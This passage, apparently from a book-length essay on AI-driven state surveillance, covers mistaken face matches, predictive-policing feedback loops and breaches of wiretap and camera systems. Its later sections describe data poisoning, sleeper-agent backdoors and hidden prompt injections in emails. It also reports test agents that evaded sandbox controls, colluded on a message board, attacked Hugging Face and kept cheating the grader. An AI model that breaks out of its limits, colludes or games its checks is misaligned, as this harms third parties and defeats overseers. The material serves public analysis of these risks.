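Acting on a mistaken flag can leave records that make the person look more suspicious later. In January 2026 British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. A face search had matched him to a picture of the suspect. Antena 3's *L-a confundat algoritmul* reports that the police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and that they photographed him again after the second arrest. The new picture gives future searches another chance to return him. Lipps has a similar problem, because prosecutors can charge her again and Fargo's police chief said he was still unsure whether she was involved.

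The same thing can happen to a neighbourhood. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the police happen to have recorded 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other. Software sends patrols in proportion to past records, and officers record only the crimes they come across. The first district then gets 60 per cent of patrols and, on average, 60 per cent of new records, so the police can never learn from the data that the districts have equal crime. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) that if one district has even slightly more crime in such a model, it eventually gets almost all the patrols. They propose giving less weight to crimes that officers found because the software had sent them there.

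Real police also learn about crime from victims who call them, which weakens the loop. The loop should therefore matter most for offences that victims rarely report. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran a predictive policing algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that drug use was about equally common in both groups.

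*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) reports a field experiment in Los Angeles that found less cause for concern. The experiment compared days when an algorithm chose where to patrol with days when human analysts did, and found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of those arrested. But the analysts also worked from police records, so the experiment cannot rule out a bias that both methods shared.

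### Human error and measurable error

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that police without software also arrest the wrong people. According to the Innocence Project, an American legal charity, mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to roughly two-thirds of the convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. Software can outperform officials. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used New York court records to simulate an algorithm that decided which defendants to jail before trial. It estimated that the algorithm could jail up to 42 per cent fewer people than judges did without increasing missed court dates.

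Software's errors are also easier to measure than errors in an officer's hunches. In a live face recognition trial in 2026, police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of them wrong, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. About 96 per cent of the alerts were right, and the system wrongly flagged about one face in 113,000. If the plotter-detecting software had that error rate, just over half its flags would be right even without a second check.

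An officer can check a face match within minutes by asking for identification, but has no quick way to establish that someone is not plotting an attack. Police may never learn whether a flag was wrong, which makes the error rate hard to measure and leaves little data for improving the software. Mistakes also affect more people when one program makes every decision. A prejudiced officer harms the people they meet, while Robodebt applied the same faulty calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. A single change could have corrected it for all of them, but the government continued the scheme for four years.

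Research for the British Home Office found that, at certain settings, the face search used on the national police database returned false positives for 5.5 per cent of Black faces, 4.0 per cent of Asian faces and 0.04 per cent of white faces, Antena 3 reports. Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, says the police inspectorate has since found that forces still use the algorithm, that some officers treat its scores as entirely accurate, and that forces do not record how they use it.

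## Break-ins that let others see what the state sees

Police systems that worked badly harmed Taki Allen and Angela Lipps. Intruders can also use a surveillance system that works well. An intruder who only reads its data leaves the system unchanged, so the operator may take months or years to notice.

### The argument against built-in access

Security researchers have argued since the 1990s that a state cannot build a way into a network for itself alone. They mostly had wiretaps in mind, but the same reasoning applies to camera networks and police databases:

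1. A surveillance system gathers valuable knowledge about people in one place.
2. Its operator needs entry points to reach that knowledge.
3. People whom the operator has not authorised can misuse those entry points.
4. A state that builds such a system therefore also creates a capability for its rivals.

Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, argues that the technology works the same way for good guys and bad guys. Hardly anyone disputes that these systems hold valuable knowledge or that the operator needs a way to reach it, but people disagree about how easily outsiders can get in and how much they gain. Intruders gain little if they could have learned the same things elsewhere.

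In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires phone companies to design their networks so that the police can tap them. The FBI had asked for the law because digital networks were making older wiretapping methods useless, according to Nextgov/FCW's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say*. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the law, extended it to broadband providers and some internet calls. Companies may develop their own tapping equipment or buy it from a manufacturer. Crystal Morin, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, points out that CALEA sets no minimum security standard for the companies.

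### The Athens phone taps

Around the time of the 2004 Olympics, someone began tapping the mobile phones of more than 100 Vodafone Greece customers, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers and the mayor of Athens. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs how the intruders did it.

A lawful tap on Vodafone's equipment needed two pieces of software. One ran in the exchanges that connect calls and could copy a conversation onto a second line. The other let staff enter a court order, switched on the copying for the number it named and kept a record. Ericsson, which made the exchanges, had included the copying software in an upgrade, but Vodafone had never bought the program that controlled it. The intruders installed their own hidden program, which switched on the copying directly and left no trace in the logs. A copy of each tapped call went to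 one of 14 prepaid phones.

The tapping lasted until March 2005. In January the intruders had updated their program and accidentally stopped some text messages from getting through, and Ericsson found the program while investigating the fault. Vodafone had it removed before the police could trace the listeners.

Nobody has stood trial for the tapping itself. In 2015 the Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former CIA officer who had worked at the US embassy in Athens. *A Death in Athens* (Bamford, 2015) reported, partly from unnamed sources, that American intelligence had set up the taps with Greek approval to protect the Games and then left them running. The US government has not confirmed this.

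The Athens break-in is good evidence that outsiders can misuse an entry point. The intruders relied on software that existed only to let the state tap phones, though the Greek police were not using it. Having to write the copying software themselves would have made the intruders' job much harder. But they still needed rare knowledge of Ericsson's exchanges, and perhaps help from inside one of the companies, so few others could have done the same.

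### What Salt Typhoon learned

In October 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a Chinese state-backed group called Salt Typhoon had broken into the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, and may have spent months inside the systems that handle court-approved wiretaps. The following month, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, blamed China. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. China denies involvement.

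It is less clear what the hackers could do inside the wiretap systems. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) says that access let them target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign. Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, instead infers from the reports that the hackers reached the portals where phone companies track wiretap requests but could not control the taps. If so, they must have targeted the calls of about 40 people, including members of Kamala Harris's campaign, through other parts of the networks, and could have done so even if CALEA did not exist.

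The list of people under surveillance exists only because the state taps phones. Suppose China has 20 agents in the United States and finds three of their numbers on the list. It can warn those three and let the other 17 carry on with less fear. Those 17 could still be under surveillance, since the list comes from only one company, but it is useful to know that they are not on it.

People can protect their calls with an encrypted app such as Signal, as the US government now advises. Uren notes that the wiretap systems cannot be protected as simply.

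### The FBI's own networks

Phone companies and the FBI both hold information about who is under surveillance. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it uses to manage surveillance. The Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident" on 23 March, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Federal rules reserve that label for breaches that are likely to harm national security or other US interests, or that expose a lot of personal information.

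*FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026) cites a source who said the incident involved a system for managing wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants. Two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the incident had exposed the phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring. They said the system stored records of whom a target was in contact with, which do not include the content of calls. In its notice to Congress, the Justice Department did not identify the hackers or specify what they had taken. *The Wall Street Journal* reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW has not confirmed.

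The hackers had reached the FBI through a commercial internet provider's infrastructure. Attackers can therefore get into a surveillance system through its suppliers' connections, which the system's operator may not be able to secure on its own.

In November the FBI began investigating an apparent breach of a much more widely used system, the National Crime Information Center. Police across the country use this database to share warrants and run background checks, according to CNN's *The FBI was hacked again* (2026). It has to accept queries from all these forces, so the FBI cannot protect it by allowing only a few entry points.

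On 4 December, *The New York Times* reported that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of this breach and others, and that the hackers had used an AI tool called Artex, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. China rejects the accusation. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* adds that investigators have not established whether the hackers obtained particularly sensitive information. The FBI has not publicly connected Artex to the breaches, but it warned in November that intruders using the tool sometimes gained privileged access (powers that ordinary users lack) in less than three hours. Sambad English's *China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool* reports that Microsoft counts Salt Typhoon among the tool's users. If attacks like these become routine, small police departments will have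 to defend their systems against methods that once required a skilled team.

### Tehran's traffic cameras

On 28 February 2026 an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran. Two days later the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Israel had hacked nearly all of the city's traffic cameras and had access to them for years (Berman, 2026, *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*). Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* reports that an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation, both anonymous, told the Associated Press that hacked cameras had been used to help plan the attack. The two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people, and Israeli officials might like their enemies to believe that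 Israel can see everything.

According to Ynet's *'We knew Tehran like Jerusalem'*, one camera showed where the guards and drivers of senior officials parked when they worked near Khamenei's office. Analysts used software to build a file on each guard, listing their home address, duty hours, route to work and the official they usually protected. Guards' routines reveal the movements of the people they protect. For example, if a minister's usual driver arrives on a Saturday morning, the minister is probably coming too.

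On the day of the strike, the cameras and hacked phone networks indicated that Khamenei's meeting was going ahead. But the video was only one of hundreds of intelligence streams, and the CIA reportedly also had a human source. Outsiders can't tell whether Israel would have found the right moment without the cameras.

During the protests of December 2025, Iran installed new cameras to monitor the crowds. A regional official told the *Financial Times*, whose report appears in *The Irish Times*, that Israel hacked the new video in real time and learned who belonged to the Basij, a paramilitary security force. When the Basij set up checkpoints in March, Israel could identify them using traffic and dashboard cameras, car registration numbers and drone footage, even though many members had stopped wearing their usual camouflage jackets. If this is right, Israel used cameras meant for monitoring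 protesters to find the regime's own enforcers, and would have had far less video of them without those cameras.

Stolen footage was harder to use before AI could search it by description. Iran hacked security cameras in Israel too, but gained little because it could not process the continuous stream of images. At the price Patel assumed for American cameras, a rival would now pay about $3,150 a year to have AI look through the video from ten cameras around Carrow's city hall, and Carrow would already have paid for the cameras.

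Hacked cameras are most useful for learning people's routines, which people abandon when bombing starts. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) cites Israeli sources who said the feeds became less useful once the war began. Iran also shut down the internet nationwide about four hours into the attack. Someone who expects a search can be very hard to find. In Gaza, Israel and its allies looked for the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar with software that could pick out his long stride in a crowd, but soldiers eventually killed him in what the military called a chance encounter.

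### Russia's response

On 26 May Alexander Bortnikov, the head of Russia's security service, the FSB, told security chiefs from other former Soviet states that the killings in Tehran were a warning sign. He said the attackers had located their victims partly through software planted in the city's video surveillance systems. This weakly confirms the *Financial Times* report, which appeared almost three months earlier and may have been his source.

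According to Kommersant, Bortnikov said that foreign platforms and AI services made such break-ins more likely, and that foreign AI models were too opaque to use in decision-making. He had an obvious interest in steering Russia's neighbours away from Western technology. Still, a buyer usually can't inspect everything a manufacturer has put into a camera. India had already set a 1 April deadline for banning Chinese cameras. Such a ban may keep out code that a foreign supplier planted on purpose, but domestic cameras can have accidental flaws that are just as useful to an intruder.

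The cameras that Russia partly shut down are separate from the network that monitors Moscow's residents. Two people familiar with the matter described the shutdown to the *Financial Times*. One of them said the system came back on only after engineers had searched it thoroughly and tried to isolate it from the internet.

The city's cameras apparently got no such protection. A Ukrainian hacker told the newspaper that outsiders still regularly hack cameras in Moscow, even around the Kremlin, but would not say whether Ukraine could analyse the footage at scale. A security official from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said of China's cameras that "there is always a way in." Both sources have reasons to exaggerate what their side can do.

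### Unprotected cameras and a cartel's hacker

Some intruders don't need much skill or the resources of an intelligence agency. In December 2025, 404 Media reported that at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras, which can turn and zoom to follow people, were open to the internet without a password. Anyone who found the right address could watch live video or download about a month of recordings. Flock said it had misconfigured a small number of devices and had fixed the problem.

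Sixty cameras are a tiny share of Flock's network, and there is no public evidence that a criminal used them. But a single camera outside a victim's block of flats or a playground they visit may be enough for a stalker. Storing the video on separate cameras instead of in a central archive did not protect it.

The US Justice Department's inspector general gives a deadlier example in a 2025 audit of how the FBI responds to surveillance of its own staff. In 2018 a person connected to the Sinaloa drug cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker, who had watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number to get call records and location data, and used Mexico City's camera system to follow the official and identify the people the official met. According to the FBI agent, the cartel used this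 information to intimidate potential informants and witnesses and, in some cases, to kill them.

This account comes from one agent repeating what the bureau learned from an informant. The public version of the audit doesn't explain how the hacker got access to the cameras. He may have paid someone who already had it, though the result for the informants was the same either way. The cartel could not easily have used people instead of cameras, because someone following an FBI official across a city for days would risk being noticed.

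### Officers who look up partners and officials who sell records

A police officer with a login can misuse a surveillance system without breaking in. Searches for anything other than police work still compromise the system, because the operator gave the officer access only for that work.

In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator that staff had deliberately misused the agency's interception systems in 12 cases since 2003. Several had looked up partners or former partners. On his first day with access, one searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. Some cases came to light only because the employee confessed, so the true number is probably higher.

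Police databases have far more users. The Associated Press found in 2016 that American police employees were fired, were suspended or resigned more than 325 times between 2013 and 2015 after misusing confidential databases. Some had searched for romantic partners, neighbours or journalists. More recently, the police chief of Sedgwick, a small town in Kansas, used Flock's plate readers 228 times in about four months to track his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend. The system logged every search, but this did not stop him from continuing.

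Other insiders sell what they can see. In 2020 a volunteer for the Russian digital-rights group Roskomsvoboda sent photographs of herself to an online seller and paid 16,000 roubles, then roughly $200. She received a list of places where Moscow's face recognition cameras had recorded her over the previous month, and an abusive husband could have bought the same list.

Journalists have used this market against the Russian state. In *FSB Team of Chemical Weapon Experts Implicated in Alexey Navalny Novichok Poisoning*, Bellingcat (2020) identified FSB officers who had followed Alexei Navalny before he was poisoned. It used phone and travel records, many of them from the black market. Russia denied that its agents had poisoned him. The FSB had been unable to keep its officers' movements out of the records that the state and companies collect about everyone in the country.

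Insider misuse predates AI, but an insider can learn more from each search once a system has joined the records together. An officer who looks up an ex-wife's number plate in an ordinary register finds her address, while in Carrow the same officer could get her movements, her messages and a summary of whom she has been seeing.

### What it costs to seal a system off

Defenders of built-in access reply that a state can secure its systems. After Salt Typhoon, John Ackerly, who managed technology policy in George W. Bush's White House and now runs a data-security company, called for clearer security standards for wiretap systems and noted that most wiretap requests are meant to keep people safe. The cryptographer Matthew Green answered that hostile states systematically target this equipment and succeed.

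The known cases don't show how often such systems fail, because a wiretap system that nobody has broken into doesn't make the news, and neither does a break-in that nobody has noticed. Some of the failures are also poor evidence of the best security a government could achieve, because the government had required little. The FCC adopted new safeguards after Salt Typhoon and then withdrew them. Senators proposed a bill in September 2026 that would make the replacement standards voluntary (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

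The operator can protect the system most thoroughly by cutting every connection between it and outside networks. In Carrow this would mean putting the computers in one guarded building. The phone companies would have to deliver location records on disks, perhaps once a day, so a patrol could no longer find out where a suspect is now. Engineers would have to install security updates by hand, and someone would have to carry alerts out of the building or read them over the radio.

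A control system loses the most function when it is isolated from other networks, because it has to send orders to other equipment. Carrow's software must be connected to the phone network to cut off a resident's phone, and to a barrier to stop someone there. A connection that carries only those orders gives an intruder fewer ways to attack than an ordinary internet link, but the system is still not isolated.

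Limiting the number of users helps too. Suppose 2,000 officers can search Carrow's files and each has a one in 1,000 chance, in any year, of selling data or losing their password to a thief. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^2000 ≈ 0.86

or about 86 per cent a year. With 20 users it would be 2 per cent. But the other 1,980 officers would have to ask one of those 20 for every search, which would bring back much of the labour that the system was supposed to save.

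Even if the central computers were isolated, an intruder could break into a street camera, or the network that carries its video, and copy the footage before it reaches them. Deleting old footage would reduce what an intruder could steal in a single break-in, but detectives could no longer look back at it. Deletion also would not stop an intruder who stays for years and copies the video as it arrives, as Israel reportedly did in Tehran.

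Russia could accept these drawbacks for the cameras around Putin, which protect a small group of people. But its city networks are useful to the police because many officers can search many cameras, and the digital ministry's plan for a single national platform would connect even more cameras.

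## Break-ins that change what the system reports or does

An intruder who copies Carrow's files learns what the city knows about its residents, but one who can also edit them controls what the city believes about those residents and sometimes what it does to them. Both kinds of break-in can start with a stolen administrator's password, which lets the thief read and change records. But a spy has good reason to leave the records alone, because people notice changes, as the Athens phone tappers discovered.

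### Four ways to alter Carrow's output

An intruder could hide a person from the system. A gang might keep a member's risk score low, delete his number plate records, or replace his face template with a stranger's so that the cameras no longer match him. Such changes are probably the hardest to discover, because nobody complains about a missing alert.

An intruder could also frame a person by altering records to place a rival's phone near a bombing or add threats to his stored messages. The explanation Carrow's agent writes for the patrol will be convincing if the forged records agree with one another. Criminals can already frame a stranger without hacking anything, by driving with a copy of the stranger's number plate.

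An intruder could blind the operator by cutting off the video from one street for an hour, or by sending the department so many false alerts that staff miss the real one. An intruder could also trigger action directly. Someone with access to the link between Carrow's software and the phone network could cut off phone service to an opposition party's organisers on the morning of an election without altering their files.

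The damage from a false record depends on how many people check it before it takes effect. Suppose an intruder raises 1,000 residents' scores to 95. A sergeant who spends 72 seconds on each alert would need 20 hours to review them all, and would probably get suspicious of the sudden increase. If the software blocks phones automatically, all 1,000 people lose service before anyone has checked. The officers who stopped the Russian musician in St Petersburg could examine his face and let him go, but an automatic block gives no officer that chance to catch the mistake.

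A human check helps against forgery only if it uses evidence that the forger could not alter. A sergeant who opens a framed resident's file will find the forged messages in it, but a call to the resident's employer might reveal that he was at work. One advantage of automation is that engineers can make the software reject unusual orders, such as more than 20 phone blocks in an hour, and it will apply that limit equally strictly day and night. But an intruder with an administrator's powers may be able to change the limit.

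### Hijacked cameras and phone masts

There is much less public evidence of break-ins that alter what a surveillance system reports or does than of break-ins used for spying. In most known cases of alteration, the intruders cut off the operator's view or broadcast a message. There seems to be no well-documented case of an outsider editing a state's surveillance records to hide or frame someone. Such cases may be rare, or operators may not discover or admit them.

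The most serious reported case is the strike that killed Ali Khamenei. According to The JC, Israel watched Tehran's cameras and also disrupted parts of the phone masts near his compound, so that phones seemed busy when called and his guards could not receive a warning. Bereziuk's *FT* puts the number of masts at about a dozen. Both accounts rely on the same *Financial Times* report, which cites anonymous sources, and neither makes clear whether anyone tried to warn the guards that morning. If the report is right, Israel interfered with the city's phones only when being discovered no longer mattered.

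Activists had disabled Iranian operators' monitors before, at Evin prison in Tehran, which holds many political prisoners. South China Morning Post's *Leaked images and footage show beatings, conditions inside Iran’s notorious Evin prison* describes a guard in the control room seeing his monitors go blank one by one and then flash the word "Cyberattack". The hackers also took video of guards beating prisoners and released it in August 2021. They said they had broken in months earlier, and Iran had not disclosed it, according to The Record's *Hacktivists leak videos of abuse in Iran Evin prison* (2021). The evidence is unusually good because the hackers filmed the takeover and the head of Iran's prisons accepted responsibility for the abuse.

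A larger attack on Tehran's city cameras followed in June 2022. According to SecurityWeek, the Mujahedin-e-Khalq (MEK), an exiled opposition group, said its supporters had taken control of more than 5,000 cameras, including some near Khamenei's office, and had sent text messages to almost 600,000 residents. An outlet affiliated with Iranian state television acknowledged a disruption, according to VOA. The group's claim that it controlled the cameras is less certain. Iran International's *Tehran’s City Council Accuses Mossad, MEK For Last Week’s Cyberattack* (2022) reports only that the attack deactivated them, which requires less access than choosing what they show.

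Activists who hacked cameras in Russia have mostly used them to play political messages. In 2022 and 2023, the artist Helena Nikonole broke into ordinary cameras in flats, bars and shops and played a manifesto against the war in Ukraine through them, as Vorkul reports in *Art alone is not enough*. On Ukraine's Independence Day in 2023, cameras in several Russian cities played an address by President Volodymyr Zelensky, according to Danyshchuk (2023), in *Zelenskyy's message and the Ukrainian anthem*. Security Affairs' *Anonymous hacked Russian cams, websites, announced a clamorous leak* reports that the hacker collective Anonymous put anti-war text over video from Russian cameras, though the text may have appeared only on the website where the group showed the video. None of these break-ins is known to have changed a police record.

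Intruders can also use a camera to get into other equipment. Moser reports in *Iranian general claims Israel, US spy via Tehran surveillance cameras* that an Iranian general, Jalali, said the hackers who attacked the Khuzestan Steel plant in 2022 first got into its camera network and then, from there, into the plant's core systems. His claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

The closest known case to framing comes from India and involves a suspect's own computer rather than a surveillance system. Police arrested the activist Rona Wilson in 2018, partly because of letters on his laptop that discussed a plot against the prime minister. Arsenal Consulting, an American forensics company that examined a copy of the disk for his lawyers, concluded in 2021 that someone had used malware to put the letters there. Indian investigators disputed this. A program that scanned everyone's files would also have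 flagged Wilson, with no more evidence than the police had that the letters were planted.

### Corrupting the AI model

An intruder can change Carrow's scores by editing the records or by making the AI misread them. The intruder can manipulate the AI through its training data, its supplier, or the messages it examines.

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means planting material there so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that the share of the text an attacker controls hardly matters. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make large models very hard to poison.

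Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of different sizes and tried to make them produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. If an attacker had to poison 0.1 per cent of the text, as was previously assumed, they would have needed about 155,000 documents.

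This result does not show that 250 documents could make a model protect one gang, because gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm. Souly and colleagues also found the same pattern for a more dangerous behaviour, complying with harmful requests, when they poisoned the smaller set of examples that developers use to refine an already trained model. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is much smaller than today's leading models.

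Developers can try to filter out suspicious documents, but later work suggests that this may fail. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model began to answer as Hitler, although each fact was harmless by itself and would not have looked suspicious to a filter.

The model in the poisoning study had been secretly trained to produce gibberish only when its input contained a hidden trigger. A supplier, or an employee with access to the training, could plant a behaviour like this without publishing anything on the web. Carrow's engineers could test the model for months and see nothing wrong, because they would not know which input to try. Bortnikov's warning about opaque foreign models was technically sound on this point.

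Researchers don't know how well further training removes a hidden trigger. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened one they had planted. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against examples of it taught some models to hide it better. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple test of these models' internal activity could usually reveal when they were about to misbehave. A city that rents a model on its supplier's servers could not run that test, and nobody knows how well the test would work on a trigger planted by someone trying to avoid detection.

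An attacker can hide instructions in the material the system examines, without access to its training or network. A language model receives its operator's orders and that material as one stream of text, and it can mistake a sentence in the material for an order. A Carrow resident could add a line to an ordinary email telling the software to treat the sender as harmless. Someone else could send a rival a message written to make the rival look dangerous. Mass surveillance is particularly exposed to this because anyone whose messages are examined can put text into the system.

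People already try this on other automated readers. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive comments. Defences exist, but in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 of them, most with a success rate above 90 per cent. The researchers could try repeatedly and see what worked. A resident who never sees his own score would find it much harder, and newer models may resist better. The harm also depends on what the model can do. If Carrow's model can only produce a score, a hidden instruction can at worst change that score, but an agent that can block phones might be tricked into blocking one.

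### The price of taking over a network

The Athens tappers needed rare expertise, and AI can now supply much of the expertise an attacker lacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network simulated by AISI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models then defeated a much harder simulated network.

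Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months on it with a security company and, unlike in the earlier test, did not deliberately leave a way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research computers, the kind of control an intruder would need to rewrite Carrow's scores. AISI ordered this attack, but agents have sometimes broken into systems without being told to.

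GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). At $168 a try, attacking 100 city networks would cost about $17,000, or less than $3,400 per captured network if only five attempts succeeded.

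Several conditions favoured the models:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks.
- No person or AI was watching for intruders, although automated protection ran on the computers.
- A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though they still had no passwords.
- One of Windows' own protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates.
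- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

An attacker in Carrow would have some of this help. A hacked street camera or an officer's stolen password could provide a similar head start. Defenders are also often less alert than their employers assume. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CISA's testers broke into two American infrastructure organisations and only one detected them. Safeguards work only on models that stay on their developers' servers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects models with similar hacking skills to become available for anyone to download during 2027, Help Net Security reports.

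The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautions that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges and none in the most difficult category. A national intelligence agency may therefore be able to keep such models out for now, but a city police department probably has weaker defences than Zero Energy did.

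Attackers have also started to use AI against governments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said an "AI-enabled" attack had hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits, and some of its services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. How much of the attack AI carried out is not public.

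## AI agents that act outside their operators' intent

Suppose Carrow's agent cuts off a nurse's phone. If it confused her with a suspect of the same name, it made an error while carrying out an order. If it followed an instruction that an outsider hid in an email, the outsider compromised the system. The agent may instead have cut her off to reduce its backlog of alerts. That would be self-directed action, because the department did not order this method and would not have approved it. Neither the nurse nor an official who sees only a list of blocked phones can tell which of these happened.

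An AI agent can act on its own without being conscious or wanting anything. It pursues a goal in the sense that a chess program pursues checkmate, by choosing steps that bring the result closer and trying another route when one fails.

### Rewards for results

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader checks only the result, training also reinforces ways of getting that result that the developer never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites an old example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

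Suppose two agents train on 100 tasks, 20 of which have no honest solution. The first solves the other 80, stops when it is stuck, and scores 80. The second also solves those 80, but searches for the answers to the last 20, finds five of them, and scores 85. If training rewards only the score, it will favour the second agent and teach it to keep searching when it should stop.

During one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and they sometimes received a reward afterwards, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI thinks this may have made the resulting model more likely to use similar methods later, though it has not shown how much it contributed to the later behaviour.

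An operator can create the same problem without training anything, simply by giving an agent an incomplete instruction. "Reduce the backlog" sets a goal but doesn't exclude the methods the department would have ruled out if it had thought of them. A human clerk would usually infer those limits. An agent may do so too, but only as far as its training has prepared it for that situation.

### Break-ins during tests in 2026

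In the best-documented case, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several of its models in July 2026 with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Each task required an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but many got around the controls, traded discoveries on an improvised message board and searched for the answers online. While searching, they got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

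Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

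During the attack, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating. But some had read online that the grader would also check how they got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

Not all the agents joined in. Some left the message board, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another wrote that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated that message as permission, although no person had given any.

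OpenAI had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the software would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, about a week after the break-in. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its models, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

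OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic mainly blamed this mistake, arguing that the models mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

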